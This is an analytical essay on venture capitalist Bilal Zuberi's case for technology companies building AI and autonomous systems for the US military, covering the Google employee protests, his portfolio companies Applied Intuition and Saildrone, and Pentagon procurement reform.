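# Bilal Zuberi's arguments for Silicon Valley building AI for US national security

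## Who Bilal Zuberi is and what the dispute over military work is about

Bilal Zuberi is an American venture capitalist who grew up in Pakistan. Venture capitalists invest in young, risky companies in return for a share of ownership. Zuberi spent about 12 years at Lux Capital, which backed several defence startups early, and has run his own firm, Red Glass Ventures, since 2025. He argues that technology companies and their investors should supply the US military with artificial intelligence and autonomous machines. People in Silicon Valley have disagreed about military work since 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to their company's work on a Pentagon drone programme.

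A lot of money now depends on that argument. Venture firms put nearly $50 billion into defence-technology startups in 2025, according to Washingtonian's *Meet DC's 2026 Leading Defense Tech Innovators* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) identified nine AI firms with Pentagon ties and counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their military work in the last fiscal year. That is well under one per cent of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion.

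### Career and financial interest

Zuberi told most of his own story on Building the Base, a podcast about the defence industry. He came from a lower middle-class family and arrived in the United States in 1995 with a full scholarship and no money. He scrubbed toilets and washed dishes at his college for $1.70 (presumably an hour), and since a call to Pakistan cost $4 a minute, he spoke to his mother for about five minutes a month. After a chemistry degree, he did a PhD in physical chemistry at MIT under the Nobel laureate Mario Molina. Research grants, some from the Air Force Research Laboratory, paid for his graduate years. Zuberi credits his education to his parents and to American taxpayers, and says he entered working life feeling "a weight on my shoulders" to do something bigger than himself. His background explains his motives well enough, but it doesn't give engineers with different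 backgrounds any particular reason to share them.

According to Deep Tech Week's *Bilal Zuberi*, Zuberi went from MIT to the Boston Consulting Group, then co-founded GEO2 Technologies, an advanced-materials company. GEO2 supplied the car industry, and he still draws on that experience when he talks about the Pentagon's suppliers. He then spent five years at the venture firm General Catalyst, where he built up its investing in "deep tech", meaning companies that depend on new science or hard engineering. At Lux Capital, he led more than 65 investments and sat on more than 35 boards, according to The Lemelson Foundation, which he advises. Bloomberg Law's *Lux Capital General Partner Zuberi Leaves to Launch New Firm* (2024) first reported his departure that December. His new firm, Red Glass, invests in companies at their earliest stages and focuses on AI in the physical world. Its fields include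 defence, national security, robotics, manufacturing, health and energy.

The two companies he backed at Lux that are most relevant here are Applied Intuition, which makes simulation software for self-driving vehicles, and Saildrone, which makes ocean drones. Zuberi has sat on the boards of both. When Lux led a $250 million investment in Applied Intuition at a $6 billion valuation, he announced it in Lux Capital's *Driving Transformation with Software and AI* and said he would stay on the board. Lux also funded Orbital Insight, which used machine learning to read satellite images without human review. Josh Wolfe, Lux's co-founder, credits Zuberi with the insight behind that deal.

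Bloomberg Government's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026) names Lux among the first backers of Anduril, a weapons maker. That was the firm's investment, and neither The Lemelson Foundation nor Deep Tech Week includes Anduril among Zuberi's own deals.

So Zuberi profits if the military buys from companies like these. He is open about this. On Building the Base he described venture investors as "fiduciaries", who manage money for pension funds and endowments, and said that defence startups now had to show "real revenues". His investments have given him a close view of what happens when a startup tries to sell to the Pentagon, and his financial interest does not make his argument wrong. But when he says what the military needs, he is often also describing what his companies sell, so those claims need checking against a source with nothing to gain from them.

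### What the companies make

Applied Intuition's software is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The simulator that tests a robotaxi can also test a driverless army truck. Saildrone makes autonomous systems, which are machines that sense, decide and act for some period without a person directing each step. These systems don't have to carry weapons. Zuberi's example on Building the Base is an ocean-going drone that needs no fuel, carries sensors and can stay at sea for months.

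The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and means a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters it detects, is a long-standing example. Much of the dispute in Silicon Valley is about how easily general-purpose AI, built by people who never meant to work on weapons, ends up helping to choose targets.

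### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, and Google was a contractor. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, describes the analysis as part of the military's "targeting workflows". Google's engineers were troubled that the software could help people decide whom to attack, even though it was not itself an autonomous weapon.

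Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at Google, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post. Many colleagues feared that the technology would single out people for killing, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, thought that if the company had been able to do this without dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line". In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo made Google's role public. Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that a number of employees had resigned by mid-May.

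More than 4,000 employees joined the protest, according to San Jose Inside's *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*. Their open letter, which In These Times quotes in *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, began with the position that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

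Google's leadership resisted at first, then declined to renew the Maven contract. It only partly met the employees' second demand, for a ban on "warfare technology". Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The ban would have covered much more, such as logistics software or battlefield communications. Beatrice Nolan writes that the revolt left Google wary of any project for the US defence industry, while In These Times maintains that Pentagon contracts remained core to its business. These accounts may differ partly because the pledge left Google free to take other kinds of military work.

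### Google's return to military AI

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge from its public principles. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* describes other technology firms dropping their limits on military work after Donald Trump's election victory, including OpenAI, which signed a $200 million defence contract.

Employees began to organise again in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. That February, nearly 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint statement that accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide and conquer" the AI companies and urged the companies to resist together (Firstpost, *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear of military*).

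Google, by contrast, agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", in a deal that Common Dreams, citing Reuters, puts at $200 million. Under the agreement, Google cannot veto lawful military decisions and must adjust its safety settings if the government asks. Common Dreams says the agreement excludes domestic surveillance without human oversight and the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Beatrice Nolan quotes softer wording, that Google's technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Experts say this clause cannot be enforced against the Pentagon, so it seems safer to read it as a statement of intent.

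Google employees sent the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter of protest while the deal was being made. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026), updated on 27 April, reported more than 600 signatories. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported more than 580, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. By 4 May the total was around 1,000, according to a researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini.

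The signatories asked Pichai to refuse all classified work because the military's classified networks have no connection to the outside, so Google cannot see what anyone does with its models there. Google would have to trust any promise about acceptable uses. In the letter, the signatories name lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as their main fears and say their concern extends further. The DeepMind researcher, who spoke to Beatrice Nolan anonymously, conceded that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on board a drone. But the researcher worried that once companies have handed over general-purpose AI on these terms, they will find it hard to tighten the terms for more capable systems.

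This time Google's management did not give in, and told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. In early May, DeepMind workers in the UK were trying to unionise, according to Fortune (2026). They wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Their union spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

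The method that worked in 2018 may have failed in 2026 partly because fewer people signed, though 1,000 names after one week is a poor comparison with the final count of a longer campaign. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, says layoffs have made staff easier to replace, and companies hope that AI will replace some of them outright. She also says that Google learned from Maven and shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees used to organise. The DeepMind researcher adds that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced it.

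These accounts come from two critics of Google, which did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Another cause, which does not depend on their accounts, is that refusing the Pentagon had become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could drop Maven at little risk to the rest of its business. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, and Anthropic, which refused them, had been shut out of military work. Google's management could tell its staff that refusing would badly hurt the company and that the Pentagon would get its AI elsewhere.

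### Where Zuberi has made the case

Zuberi's fullest statements on military work come from two podcasts that predate these events. Aviation Week, a trade publication, recorded the earlier one in November 2021 and published the transcript as *Lux Capital Explains Thinking On A&D*. In it, Zuberi and Wolfe discussed how Lux finds defence companies, which commercial technologies suit military problems, and Silicon Valley's old ties to the armed forces. Wolfe did more of the talking, including the remarks about employees who walked out over Maven and about a generation turning "anti defense". Zuberi mentioned Maven once, in passing, as an example of the data analysis that startups could do for the military.

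Zuberi was the only guest on an episode of Building the Base recorded around March 2023, during the Silicon Valley Bank crisis. The hosts were Lauren Bedula, a national-security consultant, and Jim "Hondo" Geurts, a former head of acquisition for the US Navy. Zuberi talked about his own history, how venture capital works, why startups struggle to sell to the Pentagon, what founders should do about it, and the lack of accountability he sees in both Silicon Valley and the Defense Department. Near the end he said, "This is not peacetime". The conversation was friendly, and neither host pressed him on autonomous weapons or on employees who refuse military work.

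His other appearances are less informative. In March 2024 he interviewed Qasar Younis, Applied Intuition's chief executive and a founder he had backed as an investor, for *Driving Transformation With Software and AI* (2024), which the company published. While still at Lux he also talked to the podcaster Patrick Blumenthal. According to the episode's listing on Podcast Addict, they discuss how the Pentagon views Silicon Valley, whether defence technology is in a bubble, and what the industry owes society. Since leaving Lux he has been a guest on Cobot's *Deployed*, a robotics podcast, where he argued that AI will matter more in the physical world than in chatbots.

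## Why Zuberi says technology companies should work with the military

Zuberi gives four reasons, scattered across two podcasts: Silicon Valley's history, the military's dependence on private technology, the threat from other states, and a debt to the country. These reasons differ in how much they prove. One might show that companies have a duty to do this work, another only that the work is morally acceptable or profitable. Zuberi rarely separates these claims, but the difference matters because a Google engineer who thinks the work is wrong won't change their mind on hearing that it's profitable.

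### Silicon Valley's military past

When Aviation Week asked about investors' interest in defence, Zuberi replied that it wasn't new. He said Silicon Valley grew up serving the needs of the defence industry, and then "for a while, maybe for two, three decades, we wandered off" to build the internet and online shopping.

Wolfe supplied most of the detail. He described how Stanford professor Frederick Terman urged graduate students to start companies and sell to defence contractors. Varian, which Wolfe calls the first Silicon Valley company to go public, made microwave tubes for military use. Lockheed won a contract for submarine missiles and grew from no employees in Sunnyvale to 25,000 in four years. Fortune (2024) also reports that Cold War military contracts helped create the American technology industry, so the history is broadly accurate.

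By 2023, however, Zuberi explained the separation differently. On Building the Base, he put more of the blame on the military, which startups found very hard to sell to, and on large suppliers that wanted startups only as a research arm. If that's right, companies left for commercial reasons and can return for the same kind of reasons, and nobody neglected a duty in the meantime.

The history rebuts the claim that military work betrays what Silicon Valley stands for. But it shows little more than that such work is acceptable, since people in an industry that missile contracts helped to found can still decide against making missiles. The argument also matters less than it did in 2021. Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, describes a decade of avoiding the government as over. The dispute is now about whether suppliers such as Anthropic should keep some control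 over how the government uses their products, and the story of Varian doesn't help settle that.

### Consumers first, generals last

Until 20 or 30 years ago, Zuberi says, new technology went to the military first, then to businesses, and only years later to consumers. The internet began as a Pentagon research network and reached universities and some companies before it reached homes. Then the order reversed. Zuberi says he had an iPhone before four-star generals did, and that office workers started bringing their own phones to work because their employers' devices were much worse. He now sees "all the innovation" coming from the private sector, so the military has to find a way to buy it.

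Self-driving technology fits this pattern well. When Applied Intuition (2025) announced a Pentagon contract, its chief technology officer, Peter Ludwig, said that commercial industry had "spent billions" on the infrastructure that autonomous systems need. His company sells that infrastructure, but the claim is easy to believe.

"All the innovation" is too strong, even by Zuberi's own account. In the same conversation he describes venture capital as turning inventions from universities and national laboratories into products, and Air Force grants helped pay for his doctorate. He could make his argument with the narrower claim that private firms now do much of the engineering that makes research usable.

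This argument implies that the Pentagon needs to buy from some company, but it doesn't oblige any particular one to sell, especially when competitors are willing. With OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft all supplying the Pentagon by May 2026, a Google engineer could reasonably think the military would manage without Gemini. The argument would support a duty only for a company whose product was vital and had no substitute, and for most companies it describes a large business opportunity instead.

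### "This is not peacetime"

Zuberi comes closest to arguing that technology companies have a duty to work with the military when he discusses conflict with other states. In Iraq, he says, American troops were fighting guerrillas, and the technical response was to weld plates under Humvees to protect the soldiers inside from roadside bombs. He calls China and Iran "technically sophisticated" and says a war with either would involve robotics, AI and cyberattacks. In 2023 he described the United States as "essentially at war in Ukraine" and said it needed a "wartime stance". His model was the COVID response, in which the country went from having no masks to vaccinating the population within two or three years.

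Zuberi leaves out some steps, but his argument can be strong. If software will help decide the next war, the country can't wait until the war starts to bring in its best engineers. Refusing to help may therefore harm soldiers. Wolfe added that China has made cooperation between civilian companies and the armed forces an open state policy, so Chinese companies are unlikely to stay out just because American ones do.

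Zuberi's phrase "at war" stretched the facts in 2023, when the United States was arming Ukraine but had not sent troops to fight. His evidence of instability also included a deal between Saudi Arabia and Iran, which he called a peace deal. He seems to have read it as a sign of fading American influence, though it could just as easily make a war less likely. Still, someone can think the country should prepare for war without believing it is already in one.

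This argument can support a duty only for people who accept that the threat is real and can see how a particular product would reduce it. That is easier to see for a system that spots incoming missiles than for one that could be used against Americans, and "This is not peacetime" gives an engineer no basis for distinguishing between them.

### A debt to taxpayers

Zuberi feels obligated to the American taxpayers who paid for his education. He thinks many immigrants feel a similar need to justify being in the country. He also expects that the United States will have to "assert what we consider to be fundamental American values around the world" less passively than before.

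He never lists those values. The conversation gets little more specific than one of the hosts pointing out that his sweatshirt read "defense, technology, and democracy". To his credit, Zuberi admits that the government doesn't always live up to its ideals. He says the United States "let it slide" when the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered, and he complains of corruption in the Defense Department. But these admissions weaken his argument, because if the government sometimes acts against American values, a supplier who cares about those values has to ask what each system is for.

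People who feel grateful can also choose how to give back. Some of Zuberi's early investments were in technology for detecting guns and bombs to prevent mass shootings. "I mostly invest in industries that I wish did not need to exist," he said. Another engineer with a publicly funded doctorate might help the same taxpayers by working on vaccines. Gratitude gives Zuberi a duty to do something useful and makes defence work a respectable way to do it, but it doesn't oblige even him to choose defence work.

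### From New York traffic to the desert

None of these arguments gets far unless civilian technology works in military conditions. Zuberi's main evidence that it does is Applied Intuition.

Lux came to the company through an earlier investment in Zoox, which was developing a self-driving car. Wolfe recalls visiting Zoox and wondering what staff were doing with Lux's money, because they appeared to be playing video games. They were running simulations, thousands a second by Wolfe's account, whereas a test car on the road gathers only one hour of experience per hour.

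A driving simulator models a street, the other road users and the car's sensors, and calculates what the cameras and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) would register at a given instant. The driving software uses those artificial readings to decide whether to brake or steer. The simulator then moves the car and the other road users and calculates the next readings. If the simulated car hits a cyclist, engineers can change the software and run the scene again, perhaps at dusk or with the cyclist a metre further left. They can repeat a dangerous situation that a real car might meet once a year. They still need road tests, because the model of the street may be wrong.

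Zuberi says Lux learned that simulating Waymo's cars used some percentage of Google's total computing capacity. He concluded that most carmakers, which "are not software companies", couldn't build the physics models, computing infrastructure and security on their own. Applied Intuition sells them simulation software and tools for managing test data and updating vehicles remotely. By July 2026, it had 18 of the world's top 20 carmakers as customers.

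Zuberi argues that companies building driverless tanks and Humvees face similar but simpler problems. He says dodging traffic in New York "is a much harder problem than being in the middle of a desert somewhere".

He has a point about empty deserts in peacetime, which have few pedestrians and no junctions. But they also have no lanes or kerbs, and soft sand can look a lot like firm sand. The Marine Corps awarded its first production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles, worth $20 million, only in June 2026 (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). Slow military buying may explain some of the delay, so the date alone doesn't prove that deserts are hard for autonomous vehicles to drive in.

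The bigger difference is the enemy. A New York taxi driver may be reckless but doesn't want a crash. An enemy can "jam" a vehicle by drowning out the satellite signals and radio links it relies on, "spoof" it with false signals so that it mistakes its own position, or put out decoys for its cameras. Engineers can add all of this to a simulator, but it covers only the tricks somebody thought to include, and the enemy will be looking for others.

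The military has also had to start with very little data. Self-driving companies can collect data every day on the streets where their cars will work, but nobody can record a war with China before it happens. Applied Intuition (2026) blames delays in military autonomy partly on the armed services "building their own digital environments and data collection campaigns from scratch". The company's own work for the Navy began with data collection. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that a prototype kit aboard ships gathered thousands of hours of data for training AI models before the Navy ordered a system that recognises other vessels.

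Applied Intuition could reuse the car industry's method of collecting data, retraining the model, testing it, and sending the update to the vehicle, but millions of miles of road data wouldn't teach a model to recognise a fishing boat. AAP's *Applied Intuition Delivers Flagship Data Engine Program for the U.S. Navy* describes the same cycle aboard ships. The company also bought military expertise. According to Sacra's *Applied Intuition Becomes Defense Platform*, in February 2025 the company acquired EpiSci, whose software had played a part in the Air Force's AI dogfighting tests. Zuberi is right that the tools transfer, but his remark about the desert makes the rest sound too easy.

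### Applied Intuition's military work

The contract Ludwig announced in January 2025 is worth up to $171.1 million over three years and pays for a shared platform on which the Pentagon can develop and test autonomous systems. In May 2026 the Pentagon chose Applied Intuition's tools as the basis for a programme called Autonomy Factory, which lets different military branches share test environments and data. The Navy's October order puts the company's vessel-recognition system on five destroyers, where cameras and infrared sensors will track nearby ships and warn the crew of possible collisions. Naval Today reports that the system's records can also support intelligence work. The company has agreed with the shipbuilder HII to work on an operating system for uncrewed vessels, and perhaps later for crewed warships.

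In 2021 Zuberi said of venture investors, "We're not bending metal and making tanks and bombs." Applied Intuition still doesn't make hardware, but it now writes software for munitions. AeroVironment announced in *AV and Applied Intuition Establish Strategic Collaboration to Advance Uncrewed Teaming* (2026) that the software would go into Mayhem 10, a small uncrewed aircraft that can carry a ten-pound payload, including explosives, more than 100 kilometres. One operator would supervise a team of the aircraft as they "autonomously find, fix, track, target, and engage targets".

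The companies promise "operator oversight" but don't specify whether the operator must approve each attack, so it's unclear whether Mayhem 10 would count as an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. AeroVironment also says the aircraft is designed to resist jamming and spoofing. It reports a demonstration in which several of them coordinated and adapted to different threats, but gives no results for their performance under jamming. Buyers would want those results before treating Zuberi's premise as proven.

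### Saildrone and the price of a day at sea

Zuberi's argument for Saildrone is mostly about cost. He told Aviation Week that the company could supply the Navy with autonomous boats for "thousands of dollars a day", while a crewed ship collecting the same data costs hundreds of thousands. He said the Navy could therefore do "10 or a hundred times more" with the same money, without putting a crew at risk. Taken literally, his figures mean a crewed ship costs about 10 to 1,000 times as much, so his estimate is at the cautious end of that range.

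But the comparison leaves out speed. Lux Capital's *The Endless Immensity of the Sea*, which announced a funding round for Saildrone, gives the early drones' average speed as 3 to 5 knots. A ship at 16 knots covers as much distance in a day as four drones at 4 knots. If each drone costs $5,000 a day and the ship costs $200,000, the ship is 40 times as expensive as one drone but only 10 times as expensive as four. That's still a big saving, and speed matters less if the job is to watch one patch of sea for months.

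People on shore also do a lot of the work. In *Saildrone*, Wu describes a team that monitors 40 to 50 boats at a time and human annotators who label images to train the recognition software. Saildrone keeps the boats and sells missions and data, so its daily price may well include these people. It wouldn't include the Navy's own analysts, or the crewed ship that must investigate when a drone finds something suspicious, since a drone can't board a smuggler's boat. If the Navy keeps the same number of ships, drones will increase its spending, though the extra information may be worth having. Zuberi himself talks about supplementing the Navy's efforts.

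Zuberi's claim that the drone needs no fuel holds for the smallest model, the 23-foot Explorer, but Wu notes that the 65-foot Surveyor also carries a diesel generator. Saildrone did not announce that its mid-sized Voyager could operate without GPS until March 2025, ten years after the Explorer's introduction and well after Zuberi began recommending these boats for naval work.

Saildrone began with ocean science. Lux Capital wrote about fish populations, carbon dioxide and weather, and didn't mention weapons. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Josh Wolfe on defense tech bubble risks, sail drone's pivot to gray* (2025), Wolfe says "Hondo" (evidently Geurts, who later co-hosted Building the Base) suggested painting the orange boats grey and selling to the military, which wasn't part of the original plan. By September 2023 the Navy had deployed ten Saildrone Voyagers in an exercise that mixed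 crewed and uncrewed vessels.

Saildrone is now testing weapons. During a US-led naval exercise off Hawaii in 2026, a Surveyor fired two missiles, the first launches from any Saildrone, according to a company press release in Seapower Magazine's *Saildrone and Lockheed Martin Demonstrate Missile Launch from Saildrone USV* (2026). The target was a stand-in for a fast boat. The launches were a Navy experiment rather than a deployment, and they relied on a remotely operated combat system, so they didn't make the Surveyor an autonomous weapon. The test also needed crewed ships. Szondy (2026), in *Sail-powered drone fires guided missiles in US Navy live-fire test*, reports that sensor feeds from an aircraft carrier's strike group guided the missiles.

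The Navy wants more uncrewed vessels. In September 2026 it announced plans to order 30 drone ships, ten from each of three companies, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*. Saildrone's next model, the Spectre, is 52 metres long, and the company plans to fit it with Lockheed's Mk 70 missile launcher. A vessel that large will presumably cost far more per day than the small data-gathering boats Zuberi priced in 2021, so his figures are little help in judging whether the Spectre would be a bargain.

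## Why Zuberi blames Pentagon buying for the divide

A startup can build something the military needs and still fail to sell it. Zuberi thinks this kept technology companies away from the Pentagon more than any moral objection did. On Building the Base, he said the problem arose just as founders were becoming more ambitious. They wanted to build independent companies worth billions, and no longer hoped to sell to Lockheed or Raytheon for $10 million to $30 million. He suspects the big contractors of keeping startups small on purpose, though he offers no evidence of intent.

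Others blamed the engineers. After the Maven protests, the Heritage Foundation's *Google Searching for Moral High Ground in the Wrong Places* (2018) called Google's employees "profoundly ignorant" in a way that threatened national security. In *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey told Silicon Valley that learning about national security would often mean "picking sides". If they're right, someone has to persuade the engineers, whereas on Zuberi's account better contracts would be enough for many companies.

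The timing of the split supports Zuberi's explanation. He dates it to the 1990s, about two decades before Maven, as does the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. But the Bulletin also describes founders who were making too much money from consumers and businesses to bother with the Pentagon. Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley. Even if the Pentagon had been an ideal customer, founders in 1999 might still have chosen online shopping. The Bulletin also traces distrust of the government back to Vietnam, so moral objections are older than Zuberi's account suggests.

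### The $3 part

Zuberi explains what went wrong by comparing it to the car industry, where he sold the products of his startup, GEO2. Manufacturers such as GM and Ford buy whole systems, like dashboards, from large first-tier suppliers such as Bosch and Continental. Those suppliers buy parts and technology from second-tier suppliers, including GEO2. GEO2 could reach the manufacturer only through a first-tier supplier, which kept the good contract for itself.

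Zuberi compares the Pentagon to a car manufacturer and startups to second-tier suppliers. Between them are the prime contractors, large companies that contract directly with the Pentagon and hire smaller suppliers. The five biggest receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money, according to the Bulletin.

He illustrates the problem with a part that costs a startup $3 to make. The first-tier supplier offers $3.50 under cost-plus pricing, which adds a set margin to the production cost. But the startup has already spent $25 million on research. It makes 50 cents on each part, so it has to sell 50 million to recover that money, before its investors make any profit. At a price of $8, it would have to sell five million to recover it.

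Carmakers at least buy parts by the million. If the Navy wanted 500 of a new sensor, the company would have to add $50,000 to the price of each one to recover the same $25 million.

The example fits the Pentagon less well than Zuberi implies. When the military orders a new weapon on a cost-plus contract, it normally pays for development too, so the contractor has no research costs to recover. The problem affects companies that fund research with investors' money and then get a price based only on production. Many venture-backed startups could face this, but Zuberi doesn't name a defence contract priced this way.

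Zuberi's hopeful example is Tesla, which skipped both tiers of suppliers, set up as a manufacturer and sold cars directly to drivers. He admits he lost a bet against it, and credits its success with prompting change across the whole industry, including new suppliers. But Tesla could bypass the established companies because millions of drivers were free to choose its cars, whereas a defence startup that bypasses Lockheed still has to sell to the Pentagon.

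### Fewer grants, finished products and a board

Zuberi wants the Pentagon to stop spreading its money so thinly. He says officials love to announce that 500 companies in 27 states have won grants, and he compares this to an "entitlement program". A small grant pays for some research but gives investors little reason to think the military will ever buy the result. If the Pentagon split $100 million among five companies instead of 500, each would get $20 million and could build something, rather than $200,000, which might pay one or two engineers for a year.

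The drawback is that someone has to pick the right five companies. Small grants are a cheap way to find out which companies are good, and Zuberi says research grants should continue. A sensible version of his proposal might start with many small awards and move quickly to large contracts for the companies whose prototypes work.

He also wants the military to buy finished products from commercial companies. "Without a customer, you don't have a product, you have a technology," he says. To turn software that recognises boats in a laboratory into a product, for example, a company has to find a buyer in the Navy, learn what that buyer will pay, and work out which features it can profitably offer at that price. Zuberi therefore tells founders to hire a product manager before they hire a lobbying firm or put a four-star general on the board. This is good advice for founders, but it leaves out the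 buyer's risk that a product with a paying customer can still fail in combat.

Buying finished products would solve the $3.50 problem only if the company could charge enough to cover its research. And a 1994 law, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, already requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, still had to sue under that law in 2016 to win an Army contract.

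The lawsuit helps explain why Zuberi says Palantir and the rocket company SpaceX succeeded "in spite of the DoD". He compares them to the physicist Abdus Salam, who, he says, won a Nobel Prize despite Pakistan's "terrible education system". But Palantir got about $2 million of its early funding from In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence agencies' investment arm. Zuberi himself says Elon Musk could never have built SpaceX with his money alone and had to find people willing to support him. Some parts of the government seem to have resisted these companies while others helped them. Zuberi's advice to founders depends on such help, since he tells them to look for "individual champions" inside the department who have small budgets to spend.

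His most ambitious idea is to run the Pentagon more like a company, with a board of directors above executives who are free to make decisions and reorganise. He complains that accountability now means checking that the department spent $27 million on the item it said it would buy. He also says startups lose contracts because they don't have employees in enough states to win over enough senators.

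Zuberi doesn't say who would choose the board or what power Congress would keep. A company's directors answer to its shareholders, and the Pentagon's closest equivalent to shareholders is the voters, who elect the senators who frustrate him. Neutral candidates are also scarce. The Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, gained 15 members in summer 2026, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in defence startups.

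### Easier buying in 2025 and 2026

Since Zuberi spoke, the Pentagon has adopted much of this programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the system that set detailed requirements before anyone could buy or build. Congress put officials in charge of groups of related projects, giving them some of the freedom Zuberi wanted for his executives to move money and change schedules.

Hegseth also made "other transaction" agreements the preferred way to buy software. These contracts fall outside the standard purchasing rules. Companies can pitch with slides and a video demonstration, and since 2016 the Pentagon has been able to move a successful prototype into production without another competition. The department made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they totaled $18 billion.

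The Army's agreement with Anduril looks even more like what Zuberi asked for. In March 2026, the Army merged more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements with the company into one contract worth up to $20 billion over as long as ten years (U.S. Army, 2026). Palantir signed a similar agreement in 2025, capped at $10 billion. Mathews (2026) writes in *A turning point at the Pentagon* that the Pentagon is moving from small pilot projects to big bets on a few startups.

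The $20 billion is a maximum, however, and the Army doesn't have to spend it. Anduril's president, Matt Steckman, called the contract "an ordering guide", according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026). The first order, for software to coordinate defences against drones, was worth $87 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum.

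If poor Pentagon buying was the main obstacle, startups should now be selling more, and they are. *Defense tech investors thought the war in Iran could make them millionaires* (Fore, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that contract dollars for the 15 highest-valued defence startups tripled between 2022 and the last fiscal year. Those companies still received less than one per cent of the Pentagon's contract money. For a broader group of 100 leading companies with private backing, Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) quotes a share of 0.5 per cent.

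The tripling fits Zuberi's diagnosis but doesn't confirm it, because the wars in Ukraine and Iran also increased the military's demand for drones and defences against them. Startups' small share doesn't refute him either, because the Pentagon spends heavily on things like submarines and fighter jets, which few startups sell. Their share could stay low for years even if the Pentagon bought well.

Investors have moved much faster than the government. Federal agencies committed $4.3 billion to security companies backed by venture capital or private equity in fiscal 2025, up 22 per cent, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). Venture firms put $19.8 billion into defence technology in the first three months of 2026 alone. Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, quotes Anduril co-founder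 Trae Stephens warning that a company could burn millions of dollars a month and still not "have any production contracts". Zuberi said in 2023 that investors needed to see real revenues, and the lack of them has since become a bigger problem.

Some of the remaining delay is outside purchasing officers' control. People in the industry call the gap between a working prototype and a production contract the "valley of death". *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that this gap has narrowed but that the strongest companies now face a second one. They win orders a year at a time and struggle to get a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The drone maker Shield AI, valued at more than $12 billion, has military contracts but no lasting place in the budget.

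Congress controls that money. In September 2026, officials announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions but had committed only $50 million, less than one per cent of the total. The rest depended on Congress funding the new fiscal year (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026)). Zuberi's complaint about senators fits this problem better than his complaint about small grants.

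### The case against buying faster

Margaret Mullins, who advised the deputy secretary of defense from 2023 to 2025, agrees that military buying is broken, but she thinks Silicon Valley's solution has already failed once. In her Foreign Affairs essay *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026), she criticizes the leaders of Palantir and Anduril and their investors. She doesn't name Zuberi, though much of her argument applies to him.

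Mullins points out that the Clinton administration cut military-specific rules and told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products. In the decade to 1999, the department also lost half its purchasing staff. Fewer people then had to manage more complicated contracts, and the department became worse at understanding new technology. This history is strong evidence against cutting staff but weaker evidence against buying commercial products, since the Pentagon never tried that with enough people to do it properly.

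Her objection about information is harder to answer. When the Pentagon excuses a company from reporting requirements, it loses data that would show whether the product does what the company claims, whether the company can make it in large quantities, and whether the price is fair. A competitive market would reveal some of this, but the Pentagon is often the only buyer and has few sellers to compare. Zuberi's startup must charge well above its production cost to recover $25 million. Without the company's figures, an official can't easily tell that startup from one that is overcharging.

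Defenders of the new approach reply that fixed prices protect the taxpayer. Every order under Anduril's Army agreement has a fixed price, so the company must pay for any overrun. Mullins says that when the Pentagon relied on such contracts in the past, costs and delays grew and the government was left with the risk. But Boeing absorbed more than $7 billion in losses on the KC-46 tanker aircraft, Mathews reports, so that contract protected the government from much of the cost. A loss that size would bankrupt almost any startup, however, and the soldiers who depended on its product would need another supplier.

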